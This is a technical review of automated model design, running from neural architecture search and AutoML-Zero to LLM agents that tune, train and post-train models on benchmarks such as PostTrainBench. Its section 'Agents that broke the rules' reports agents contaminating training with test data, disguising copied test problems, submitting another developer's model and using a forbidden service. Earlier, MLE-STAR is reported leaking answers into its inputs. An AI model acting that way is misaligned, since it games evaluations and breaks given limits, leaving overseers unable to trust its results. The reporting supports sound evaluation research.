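NAS-Bench-201, which Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang released in 2020, resembles the toy network with one more intermediate result. Its cell has six connections with five options each, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible networks. The best one reaches 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but DARTS chose one that scored only 54.3%. It had filled the cell with connections that pass data on unchanged. These probably gain an early advantage because they work immediately, while a convolution is useless until its weights are trained.

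Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting results with and without training tricks, averaging over several runs, testing on several data sets, and counting the computation used to tune the search method itself. Benchmark tables still have limits, because people choose which networks go into them, and a strategy that developers tune on one table may do worse elsewhere.

### AutoML-Zero: starting from basic mathematics

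A wider search space contains more possible networks, but good ones are rarer. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google took this widening to an extreme with AutoML-Zero, which searched for whole learning algorithms, including the rule that updates the weights, without layers or gradients as ready-made parts.

Each candidate was a short program with three functions, one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from an example. The functions began empty, and evolution filled them with instructions from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, change its inputs or rewrite a whole function.

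Most random programs of this kind learn nothing, so the evolutionary search had to test a huge number. On simple problems, it rediscovered linear regression. On data generated by a hidden two-layer network, it found a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. On the task of telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart, it rediscovered several known techniques, such as adding noise to the inputs, normalising the gradients and averaging the weights over time. The best program reached about 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a two-layer network that the researchers had designed. With very few training examples, the search added noise inside the model, much like a standard method of preventing memorisation. When training had to be short, it found a learning rate that falls over time.

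AutoML-Zero was limited to small problems. It had to test each candidate program in a fraction of a second, so Real and colleagues compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to at most 256. The candidate programs had no loops, so evolution would have had to build a deep network one layer at a time, and it never found convolutions. The search also still relied on some human assumptions, because people had supplied the three-function structure, the list of operations, and the tasks and scores that guided it.

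### Searches inside language models

Recent work on language models has moved towards narrower searches that reuse a trained model. These searches usually target *attention*, the operation that lets a language model draw on earlier text. Full attention compares each word fragment with every earlier one, so a text of 32,000 fragments needs about 512 million comparisons in each layer. *Window attention* compares each fragment only with those within a fixed distance before it. With a window of 512 fragments, the same text needs about 16 million comparisons per layer. *Linear attention* compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, which takes less computation for long texts but can lose a detail such as a phone number. A hybrid model uses full attention in some layers and a less computationally demanding kind in the others, and the search selects which kind each layer uses.

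NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron, from August 2025, began with a trained model that used full attention in every layer. Its developers added linear attention as an alternative in each layer, trained the combined network with weight sharing, and searched it for the few layers where full attention mattered most. They then compared existing types of linear attention and adjusted their sizes to run fast on the hardware. NVIDIA reported that the model generated text up to 53.6 times as fast as comparable full-attention models on very long inputs, with similar or better accuracy. The search stages used 200 billion word fragments, far more than most research groups can process.

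Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, published a much cheaper method in May 2026. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model, and trained a linear replacement for each attention layer to imitate the original. The search then works like DARTS, with a softmax mixture of full, window and linear attention in 35 of the layers. It leaves all the model's weights frozen and trains only the 105 numbers that set the shares, minimising

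$$L_{\text{search}}=L_{\text{KL}}+\lambda\sum_l\left(p^{(l)}_{\text{full}}+0.125\,p^{(l)}_{\text{window}}\right)$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the hybrid's predictions differ from the original model's. The sum penalizes each layer according to its type of attention, with window attention penalized an eighth as much as full attention and linear attention not at all, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the search would choose full attention everywhere. During the search, the program gradually sharpens the softmax so that each layer's mixture is close to a single choice by the end. It then keeps that choice for each layer and trains the resulting hybrid to match the original model.

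One search takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU and uses 12.3 million word fragments, or 0.006% of Jet-Nemotron's total. Chen and colleagues ran about 50 searches to find the layouts they reported, which raises the share to about 0.3%. A single search is a small part of the total computing time, since preparing the linear replacements took another 2.5 hours and each final model needed ten hours on two GPUs.

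They tested accuracy on RULER, which measures how well a model finds and tracks information in a text:

| Model | Full / window / linear layers | RULER score at 4,096 fragments | Time per fragment, 4K context | Time per fragment, 32K context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 / 0 / 0 | 91.1 | 14.9 ms | 50.1 ms |
| DASH, high budget | 17 / 6 / 13 | 91.4 | 22.1 ms | 28.1 ms |
| DASH, medium budget | 8 / 8 / 20 | 87.6 | 22.6 ms | 22.8 ms |
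| DASH, low budget | 4 / 7 / 25 | 73.6 | 22.3 ms | 22.3 ms |

The high-budget hybrid generates text 1.8 times as fast as the original with a 32K context. But Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with a 4K context, where the high-budget hybrid matches the original's accuracy but all three hybrids are slower. The results therefore don't show how accurate the hybrids are at the context lengths where they are faster.

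Where full attention is placed clearly matters when few layers use it. With full attention in five layers and linear attention in the rest, the layout found by Chen and colleagues' search scored 72.5, while an evenly spaced layout scored 18.5 after the same training. With 18 full-attention layers, the searched layout scored 90.8 and the evenly spaced one 78.0. Rules that rate each layer's importance come much closer to the search than even spacing does. The best published rule reached 70.8 with five layers, compared with 73.0 for DASH after training of similar length. Chen and colleagues did not report the average score of randomly drawn layouts with the same budget, which is the baseline Yang and colleagues recommended.

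DASH's medium-budget model also scored 87.6 on RULER, against about 84 for both released Jet-Nemotron models. This is weak evidence about which search method is better, because the models differ in size, starting point and training, and Jet-Nemotron's developers were aiming for speed on much longer texts.

In *Neural Attention Search Linear*, Deng, Winje and colleagues (2026) let the choice of attention depend on the text. Their model splits its input into blocks and predicts whether later text will need each block's details. If so, the block gets full attention. The rest go into a linear summary. The model learns to make this choice alongside its ordinary weights, so the method doesn't need a pretrained model.

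| Decision | Zoph and Le's controller | AutoML-Zero | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to start | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| What goal | Researchers choose accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Researchers choose accuracy on small tasks | Researchers choose similarity to the original model and a weight for cost |
| What data | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| What method | The controller picks filters and connections | Evolution writes the model and its learning rule | Gradient descent picks one of three kinds of attention for each layer |
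| How to check the result | Validation images, then a test set | Validation tasks, then a test set | Public benchmarks |
| Whether to release it | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

DASH takes little compute largely because it builds on earlier work. The developers of Qwen2.5 had already trained their models on up to 18 trillion word fragments, about 26,000 times as many as DASH uses to prepare the linear layers and train one final model. People also invented all three kinds of attention that DASH chooses from. The search can move full attention from one layer to another, but it can't invent a fourth kind. When Jet-Nemotron's developers wanted a better form of linear attention, they designed it themselves.

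## Do language-model agents search better than AutoML?

People make most of the decisions before an AutoML program tries its first setting. At the bank, someone chose to predict which customers will close their accounts, rather than which ones would stay if the bank offered them a discount. Someone put the data together and left out any column that reveals the answer, such as the date of an account-closing letter. Someone picked the measure of success, which is easy to get wrong. If only 5% of customers leave, a model that predicts nobody will leave is 95% accurate but useless. People also defined the search space and set the budget.

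AutoML therefore makes only one of the six decisions, which method to choose from a list. A language model that can write code can make that decision without a list.

### An agent that edits the training program

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, attracted wide attention with *autoresearch*, in which an agent tries to improve the training of a language model with about 50 million weights. The agent may change anything in the training program, including the model's architecture, but not the code that prepares the data and measures the result. After each change, the program trains a new model from scratch for five minutes and tests it on held-out text. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise returns to the best version so far.

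The score is the number of *bits per byte*:

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the word fragment at position $t$, $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes (an English letter takes one). A lower score is better. Guessing evenly among all 256 bytes would score 8, and Karpathy's starting program scores about 0.99. Because each trial runs for a fixed number of minutes, a change can lower the score either by teaching the model more per example or by making the code run faster.

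Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they made training a larger model 11% faster. This is a useful check because changes that had scored well by luck wouldn't have helped the larger model.

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. He answered that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

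### Nine methods on the same task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Karpathy's program. A script extracted 14 hyperparameters from the program, such as the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates, and the researchers set a range for each. Eight methods searched this space: four classical ones, three that relied on a language model, and a hybrid called Centaur. In a ninth method, a language model rewrote the program itself. Each method got 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and the researchers ran every search with three random seeds. The 24 hours didn't include the time language models spent writing their proposals.

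| Method | Best score, average of three seeds | Spread across seeds | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B chooses the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B edits the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| SMAC (Bayesian optimisation) | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
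| Claude Opus 4.6 edits the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models editing code narrow the gap to the best classical methods without closing it. For Opus 4.6, the gap to TPE is 0.0002. With three seeds each, the standard error of the difference is

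$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2+0.0027^2}{3}}\approx 0.0019$$

which is nearly ten times the gap, so this is a tie. The agent was also weaker than the one Karpathy described. For each trial, the language model received one prompt and had to return a complete program, without tools or internet access.

The evidence is much clearer when the language model has to choose from the 14 settings. Qwen3.5-27B hardly improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. Between trials, it moved about a seventh as far through the search space as TPE. It avoided crashes by staying close to settings that already worked.

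### Memory failures and Centaur

In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, a trial crashed if training needed more than 80 gigabytes of GPU memory. Two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model in place of the surrogate, crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, even though LLAMBO is meant to learn from past trials. TPE and CMA-ES update their statistics by a fixed formula after each trial and so move away from settings that crash, whereas a language model has to work out the pattern again each time from a long list of past trials.

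Ferreira and colleagues write that avoiding these failures matters more than trying varied settings. Lost time can't be the main reason, though, because each crash took less than 30 seconds, and random search's 320 or so crashes used at most 2.7 of its 24 hours. SMAC also crashed more than twice as often as CMA-ES but scored about the same. A high crash rate is probably better read as a symptom, since a method that keeps returning to settings that crash may be making equally poor use of its other results.

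Centaur combines the two kinds of search. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial, and in 30% of trials the language model may replace them with its own. In those trials, the model receives the proposed settings, the centre, step size and shape of CMA-ES's distribution, the five best results and the last 20 trials. CMA-ES learns from every result, including those from settings the language model chose.

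In one trial, CMA-ES proposed full attention in every layer, a batch size of 61 and a total batch of 133,143 word fragments. The language model switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and rounded the batches to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. This gave the best score in that run so far. CMA-ES has no information about GPUs beyond the scores it receives, so it would have needed many trials to find this pattern.

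With Opus 4.6, Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors. This is encouraging, but it comes from only three seeds. The paper claims that Centaur beats every classical method even with a language model of 0.8 billion weights, but its lead over TPE in that case was only 0.0002. The language model's proposals were no better than CMA-ES's on average. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined, it chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements. When Qwen3.5-27B chose over 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, far behind CMA-ES alone.

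### Newer models on the same program

More capable models have since replaced Opus 4.6. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) turned Karpathy's program into nine efficiency contests. The goal in each is to minimize a quantity such as the number of weights or the training time, rather than the score, while keeping the model below 1.05 bits per byte. Six agent harnesses running Claude Opus 5 competed with TPE, each with up to 100 ten-minute trials per contest.

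TPE came last in all nine. It cut the training time needed to reach the required score from 600 seconds to 510, while the agents cut it to between 210 and 270. TPE reduced the number of weights from 50 million to 26 million, and the agents reduced it to between 13 and 18 million. The experiments used a single random seed, but these gaps are too large for that to matter much.

The contests have different goals from Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, and most of those goals reward changes that a list of settings can't express. In the contest for the smallest model, for example, agents found that the program could store one layer and apply it eight times, with separate adjustable numbers to scale its effect at each step. No combination of depths, widths and learning rates describes that network. The contests therefore show how much a fixed search space can limit results, but not whether Opus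 5 would beat TPE at choosing the original 14 settings.

More elaborate harnesses didn't reliably improve results. A simple harness that makes one change at a time and keeps it if it helps ranked second with both Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Programs chosen in short trials can also do worse in longer ones. Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for an hour, and all six finished behind the original program, although most had been ahead for the first 40 minutes or more. The search had fitted them to ten-minute runs. In two of them, the learning rate had dropped almost to zero within the first half hour. A new search with one-hour training runs, which could reuse the earlier ideas, beat the original program, with 0.9112 bits per byte against 0.9295.

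### What if there are only five trials?

Classical methods need past trials to learn from, so language models should have their largest advantage when trials are few. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five trials on each of 30 published machine-learning projects, with about a tenth of the original training budget per trial. A score of 0 means matching the result from the starting settings, and 1 means matching the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 0.31, while random search scored −0.03 and TPE −0.11.

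Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts the last trial instead of the best one. For random search, the last trial is just another random draw, and TPE has little data to work from after four trials. Anyone using these methods in practice would keep the best result. The same rule applied to the agents and exposed a weakness in them too. They were better at finding a good setting early than at improving on it. Huai and colleagues found that the agents' later trials often brought no further gain or lost an earlier one.

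### Do agents only tune?

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues from 10,469 experiments that agents free to change anything do more than adjust learning rates. Over 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed models to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Each design combined a backbone, which is a pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers, with an encoder that tracks how those numbers change over time.

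Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between groups:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of experiment $i$, $\bar y$ is the overall average, and group $g$ has $n_g$ experiments with average $\bar y_g$. The result was 94%, leaving 6% for hyperparameters. When each group contributed ten experiments, so that large groups no longer dominated, the result fell to 50%.

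A high value means that architecture matters for this task, which would be true no matter who chose the designs, so neither figure shows that the agents searched well. Li's own check on a second set of collision videos also found a high value, 75%, using 31 designs drawn at random.

The comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents' best model had an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks collisions above ordinary driving) of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random designs. But Li began counting the agents' experiments after fixing the last of four bugs. By then the agents had seen thousands of results and had moved towards V-JEPA 2, the backbone that dominated the best designs, while random search had no earlier results to use. Li compared the agents with TPE only by having TPE choose from designs that the agents had already made, so the study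 doesn't show whether the agents search better than TPE.

The agents did go beyond the initial design space at least once, by joining the outputs of three backbones. The best such design ranked tenth. The agents also missed bugs in the software, which is a risk for any system that runs its own experiments. For much of the campaign, the software did not apply the agents' choice of loss or of how to combine frames, and it tested models on the wrong data. The agents kept drawing conclusions from these results until people found the bugs, which had affected about 8,975 experiments.

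### Agents in Kaggle competitions

Machine-learning engineering agents do more of the work than autoresearch does. They receive a task description and a data set, and must write all the code, from data cleaning to final predictions. The usual test is MLE-bench, which OpenAI researchers built from past competitions on the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough among the human entries. Most teams use the Lite version, which has 22 competitions.

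MLE-STAR, a Google agent from 2025, begins with a web search for suitable models, because language models tend to choose familiar ones. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model proposing logistic regression, a very simple method, for classifying offensive comments. The agent then switches off parts of its program one at a time to find which matters most, and tries several replacements for that part. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won medals in 63.6% of attempts. The paper compares this with 25.8% for an earlier agent, AIDE, but AIDE ran on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. MLE-STAR scored 43.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

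In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the skill into the model's weights instead of building it into the harness. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on recordings of stronger models at work, then used reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Because a full attempt can last 12 hours, they gave rewards along the way. Each time an experiment finished, the decisions since the previous result shared a reward, from −1 for a crash to about 2 for a gold-medal score. The medal rate rose from 37.9% to 62.1% after fine-tuning and to 72.7% after reinforcement learning. A standard reinforcement learning method that compared whole attempts lowered the fine-tuned model's rate to 56.1%.

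That puts MLExpert level with the much larger Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5, and behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 77.3%. One competition is worth 4.5 points, so GPT-5.6 Sol leads MLExpert by one medal.

These results don't show whether agents search better than AutoML, because neither paper's main results include a conventional AutoML system. Most such systems handle tables, while the competitions also involve images, text and sound, so the agents' clearest advantage is that they handle more types of data. The competitions are also old and public, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have been trained on discussions of the solutions.

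| Decision | TPE on the 14 settings | Autoresearch | MLExpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to start | Researchers | A person starts the loop; the agent starts each trial | Researchers start the task; the agent starts each experiment |
| What goal | Researchers | Karpathy chose bits per byte | The competition sets the measure |
| What data | Researchers | Fixed | The competition supplies it; the agent prepares it |
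| What method | TPE, within ranges that people set | The agent, anywhere in the training program | The agent |
| How to check the result | Fixed code | Fixed code | The agent's own validation, then a hidden test |
| Whether to release it | People | The loop keeps a change if the score improves | The agent chooses what to submit |

Letting the agent write its own validation code creates a risk that a fixed evaluator avoids. In one competition, MLE-STAR built input columns from the answers it was supposed to predict. Its validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, while its test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. Nam and colleagues added a second language model that checks each program for such leaks before it runs.

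### Giving an agent a surrogate model

Centaur lets a language model make occasional suggestions to a classical search. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, put the agent in charge and gave it a Gaussian process as a tool. Their agent, Sara, can ask for a suggestion, ask what result a setting would probably give, narrow the ranges or change the acquisition function. It then decides what to try. They compared it with Ax, a well-tuned Bayesian optimiser, and with LLAMBO and Centaur, running Claude Opus 4.8 in all three language-model methods. The table shows how far each method's best result was from the best possible one, as a median over ten runs:

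| Problem | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical function with 10 settings, no description | 4.33 | 17.37 | 11.72 | 4.00 |
| Simulated Heck reaction, with description | 2.25 | 24.58 | 39.04 | 0.73 |
| Simulated Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, with description | 7.43 | 38.78 | 66.87 | 0.34 |
| Tuning a neural network, with description | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 |

In the chemistry problems, the language model could use what it had learned about named reactions to start at a plausible temperature and catalyst level. LLAMBO started well for the same reason but then stopped improving, while Sara used the surrogate to refine the settings. Ax also got close to the best yield, but needed many more trials to find the right region. When Brunzema and colleagues withheld the description, Sara improved at about the same rate as Ax, so its advantage came from prior knowledge.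 On the neural network, that knowledge was nearly enough without the surrogate.

They also tested the agent without the surrogate. On standard test functions, the agent sometimes recognised the function from its results and used what it remembered, even though the researchers had renamed the settings and moved the best point. On randomly generated functions with 12 or 16 settings, which no model could have memorised, the agent did clearly better with the surrogate than without it.

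Brunzema and colleagues tested Centaur on 11 problems, and it did worse than Ax on all of them, so its win on Karpathy's program may not carry over to other tasks. They suggest that Centaur starts too slowly because it runs several CMA-ES trials before it uses the language model.

In another experiment, the instructor changed the task halfway, from finding the best model within a computing limit to mapping the whole trade-off between quality and computing. Sara rewrote the problem and kept all the earlier results. A person still chose the new goal but only had to state it in words, whereas an ordinary optimiser would have needed a person to reconfigure it.

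For a fixed list of settings and a few hundred trials, a language model is a poor replacement for TPE, which keeps a reliable record of what has worked. Language models are most useful when there is money for only a handful of trials, or when nobody has listed the best change. Sara can't yet combine a surrogate with free editing of code, because a surrogate such as a Gaussian process needs a measure of how similar two trials are. That similarity is easy to calculate for learning rates of 0.03 and 0.06, but not for two rewrites of a training program.

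## Can an AI agent train another model from start to finish?

Autoresearch gives its agent a working training program, a fixed data set and a score to lower. An engineer who turns a raw language model into a useful one starts with much less and has to find or write the training data, build the training program, fix it when it breaks and finish on time. In March 2026, a research group based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, released a benchmark that gives an agent this entire job.

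### Ten hours and one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers post-training. The agent receives a *base model*, which has had only its initial training on raw text, and must raise the model's score on a given test. It has internet access, ten hours and one H100 GPU, but no starter code, data or suggested settings. Each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, is paired with each of seven tests, which makes 28 jobs.

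The agent may use any data and training method, but it must not train on the test questions, alter the scoring code or submit a different model. Another language model checks each run's code for violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score.

Rank and colleagues published a log of one job, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions from descriptions. Opus wrote a to-do list, checked the clock and tried the base model on 20 problems, none of which the model solved. Opus then searched the web for a public set of coding exercises and wrote a LoRA training program. The program included a list of more than 70 function names from the test and a filter to remove exercises that contained any of them.

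Opus set the first training run to go through 203,178 examples twice. The command hit a time limit and stopped after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when the run was 38% done and had nine hours to go. Opus had just under four hours left, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size and made a single pass. This run finished.

The trained model then failed to load because it lacked a configuration file that Gemma 3 needs for handling images. Opus diagnosed the problem and downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With less than an hour left, Opus trained once more on 30,000 examples and submitted the resulting model, which scored 37.3%. The job took a little over nine hours and cost $4.62 in Opus fees.

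Opus worked competently but made one serious mistake, which it could have caught by timing the first few hundred steps and seeing that the run needed almost 15 hours. The benchmark also has a weakness. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and Opus used 150 of them to check its progress, so most of the final test consisted of problems it had already used. This hardly matters when an agent compares two models, but if it compared dozens, the best score would be partly due to luck.

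### What the scores mean

The overall score is a weighted average over the seven tests. If $b_i$ is the base models' score on test $i$, $o_i$ the score of the official versions that the developers post-trained themselves, and $s_i$ the agent's, then test $i$ has a weight proportional to $1/(o_i-b_i)$. With $B$, $O$ and $S$ for the three weighted averages, it follows that

$$\frac{S-B}{O-B}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{s_i-b_i}{o_i-b_i}$$

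The right-hand side is the share of the gap between base and official models that the agent closes on each test, averaged over the tests. Base models score 7.5% overall and official versions score 51.1%. The best agent in the first results, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, closing about 36% of the gap.

Much of that gain came from getting the models to answer in the right form. The base models scored 18.1% without any training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, the base models scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often failed to give a valid answer. Opus 4.6 raised this to 25.5%, which is no better than guessing but closes 61% of the gap to the official models' 36.2%. It also raised the score on *function calling* (turning a request into a correctly formatted command) from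 1.5% to 75.9%. These two tests account for 60% of its overall gain.

Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily through repairs like these. They thought coming close to the official models would probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods.

### Winning on one target

Agents beat professional teams at function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version. An agent's version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84% for the version from its developer, Hugging Face. Rank and colleagues also count GPQA as a win, because an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. But the test has 448 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference is too small to show which version is better.

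Function calling suits an agent with only ten hours to train a model, because the answers are short, the format is strict, and public data sets contain many examples. Google also had to produce one model that could chat, reason, write code, work in many languages and refuse harmful requests, while the agent could give up all those abilities to raise one score. The benchmark tests each model only on its target task, so nobody measured how much worse the agent's model became at other tasks.

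The overall comparison also gives the agents an advantage, because each official model takes all seven tests, whereas an agent trains a separate model for each one. The agents' models still score lower on average, because competition maths and creative writing require more than the right format, and developers use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training.

The agents could have used any training method, but all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of jobs and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Many agents also stopped early, some after two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often quit well before the tenth hour. The harness also affected scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one. Epoch AI, a research group that follows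 the public leaderboard, records the harness next to each score.

### Newer agents and more structure

Scores have risen quickly. The best agent in the conference version of *PostTrainBench* scores 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists later scores of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses the same baselines, 7.5% and 51.1% (the official models' average), and GPT-5.6 Sol closes about 66% of the gap between them. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.8% on version 1.2 of the benchmark, but that score can't be compared with 51.1% because changing the tests also changes the official models' average. For example, leaving out function calling alone would lower that average to 48.4%.

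Another way to raise the score is to give the agent more guidance. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns the working habits of human engineers into four sets of tools and rules. For data, the agent must look at how the test presents its questions before choosing a format. For training, it must use one standard program and make a small trial run before a long one, which might have saved Opus 4.5 more than five hours. After each run, it must use the official scoring program and look at 15 sample answers. It also keeps a log of what it tried, why, and what to do next.

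With GPT-5.4, this raised the score from 23.2% to 26.9%. That 3.7-point gain could be partly luck, since Rank and colleagues' own runs of GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The gain with a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is more convincing, as its score rose from 12.1% to 19.6%.

Yu and colleagues also removed one set of tools at a time, using a single base model. The agent scored 32.6% with all the tools and 26.7% with none. Removing only the training tools lowered the score to 20.2%, which is worse than having no tools. Either the tools depend on each other or a test on one base model is too noisy. The failure counts are easier to interpret. With all the tools, 7.6% of the agent's attempts to test a model failed, compared with 22.8% without the evaluation tools and 19.6% without the log. An agent that loses track of which model it trained last, or where it saved it, wastes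 hours it could have used to try a better idea.

TrainExplorer addresses two other weaknesses of agents, which tend to keep refining their first idea and often change several things at once. If an agent adds worked solutions to the data and also changes how the program packs examples together, it can't tell which change affected the score. In TrainExplorer, a planning agent first uses a library of over 300 research papers to draw up a list of strategies for the job. One agent then proposes a single change to the data or the training, a second carries it out, and a third compares the results with those from before the change.

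With GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, TrainExplorer scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in the Claude Code harness. TrainExplorer switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In a test on the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% without the one-change rule.

| Test | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official versions |
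|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
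| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

TrainExplorer beat Claude Code with the same model on all seven tests. Function calling alone contributed 3.3 of the 7.3 points gained.

Both systems also rely on people for part of the work. Yu and colleagues chose the training program and the order of work, and human researchers wrote the papers in TrainExplorer's library.

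### Agents that broke the rules

Some agents raised their scores by reward hacking. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for violations, and it found test material in the training data in 23 cases across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 of these cases in 84 runs (14%), and eight of them involved HumanEval. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive case and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

The cases differ in how deliberate they look. Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it, and one wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Others copied test problems into data they labelled as synthetic, and Opus 4.6 once changed the function names in the copies. In another case, Opus 4.6 used a public data set containing problems derived from the test, which could easily have been an accident. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on function-calling test data, apparently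 because the public copy of that test is labelled "train".

Kimi K2.5 broke a different rule by submitting the developer's finished model after its own attempts produced only garbage, and it wrote in a code comment that it had done so. GPT-5.1 Codex Max once wrote that it must not use a paid OpenAI service to generate training data, then used one about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had dropped out of its context window by then.

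There is only thin evidence for their suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more. They base it on Opus 4.6, which had both the best score and the most violations. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no violations, while Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3% and cheated on four different tests. The checker can also miss violations or flag ones that didn't happen.

### Settings or learning algorithm?

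An agent can improve a training program by adjusting its settings, such as training for longer, or by changing how the model learns, such as using a different loss. A better learning algorithm could help every later training run, so *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of change agents make.

Chi and colleagues chose ten research projects, each with its own training code, ranging from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to image generation. An agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code, and can run a quick test any number of times. The researchers then run the rewritten code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluation that the agent could not use. They also run the original code under the same conditions.

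A score of 0.1 means matching the original code, and 1 means a perfect result. One project removes weights from a language model while trying to preserve its predictions. The original code leaves an average loss of 3.98, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A submission that cut the loss to 2.79 would score

$$0.1+0.9\times\frac{3.98-2.79}{3.98}\approx 0.37$$

Six models, most of them tested at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts did worse than the original code. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250. A perfect score is often impossible because no model can predict every next word with certainty, so these scores understate how well the models did.

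Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the same learning procedure and adjusted settings such as hyperparameters, training length and model capacity. The other 122 changed the loss, the feedback, the update rule or the data. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141.

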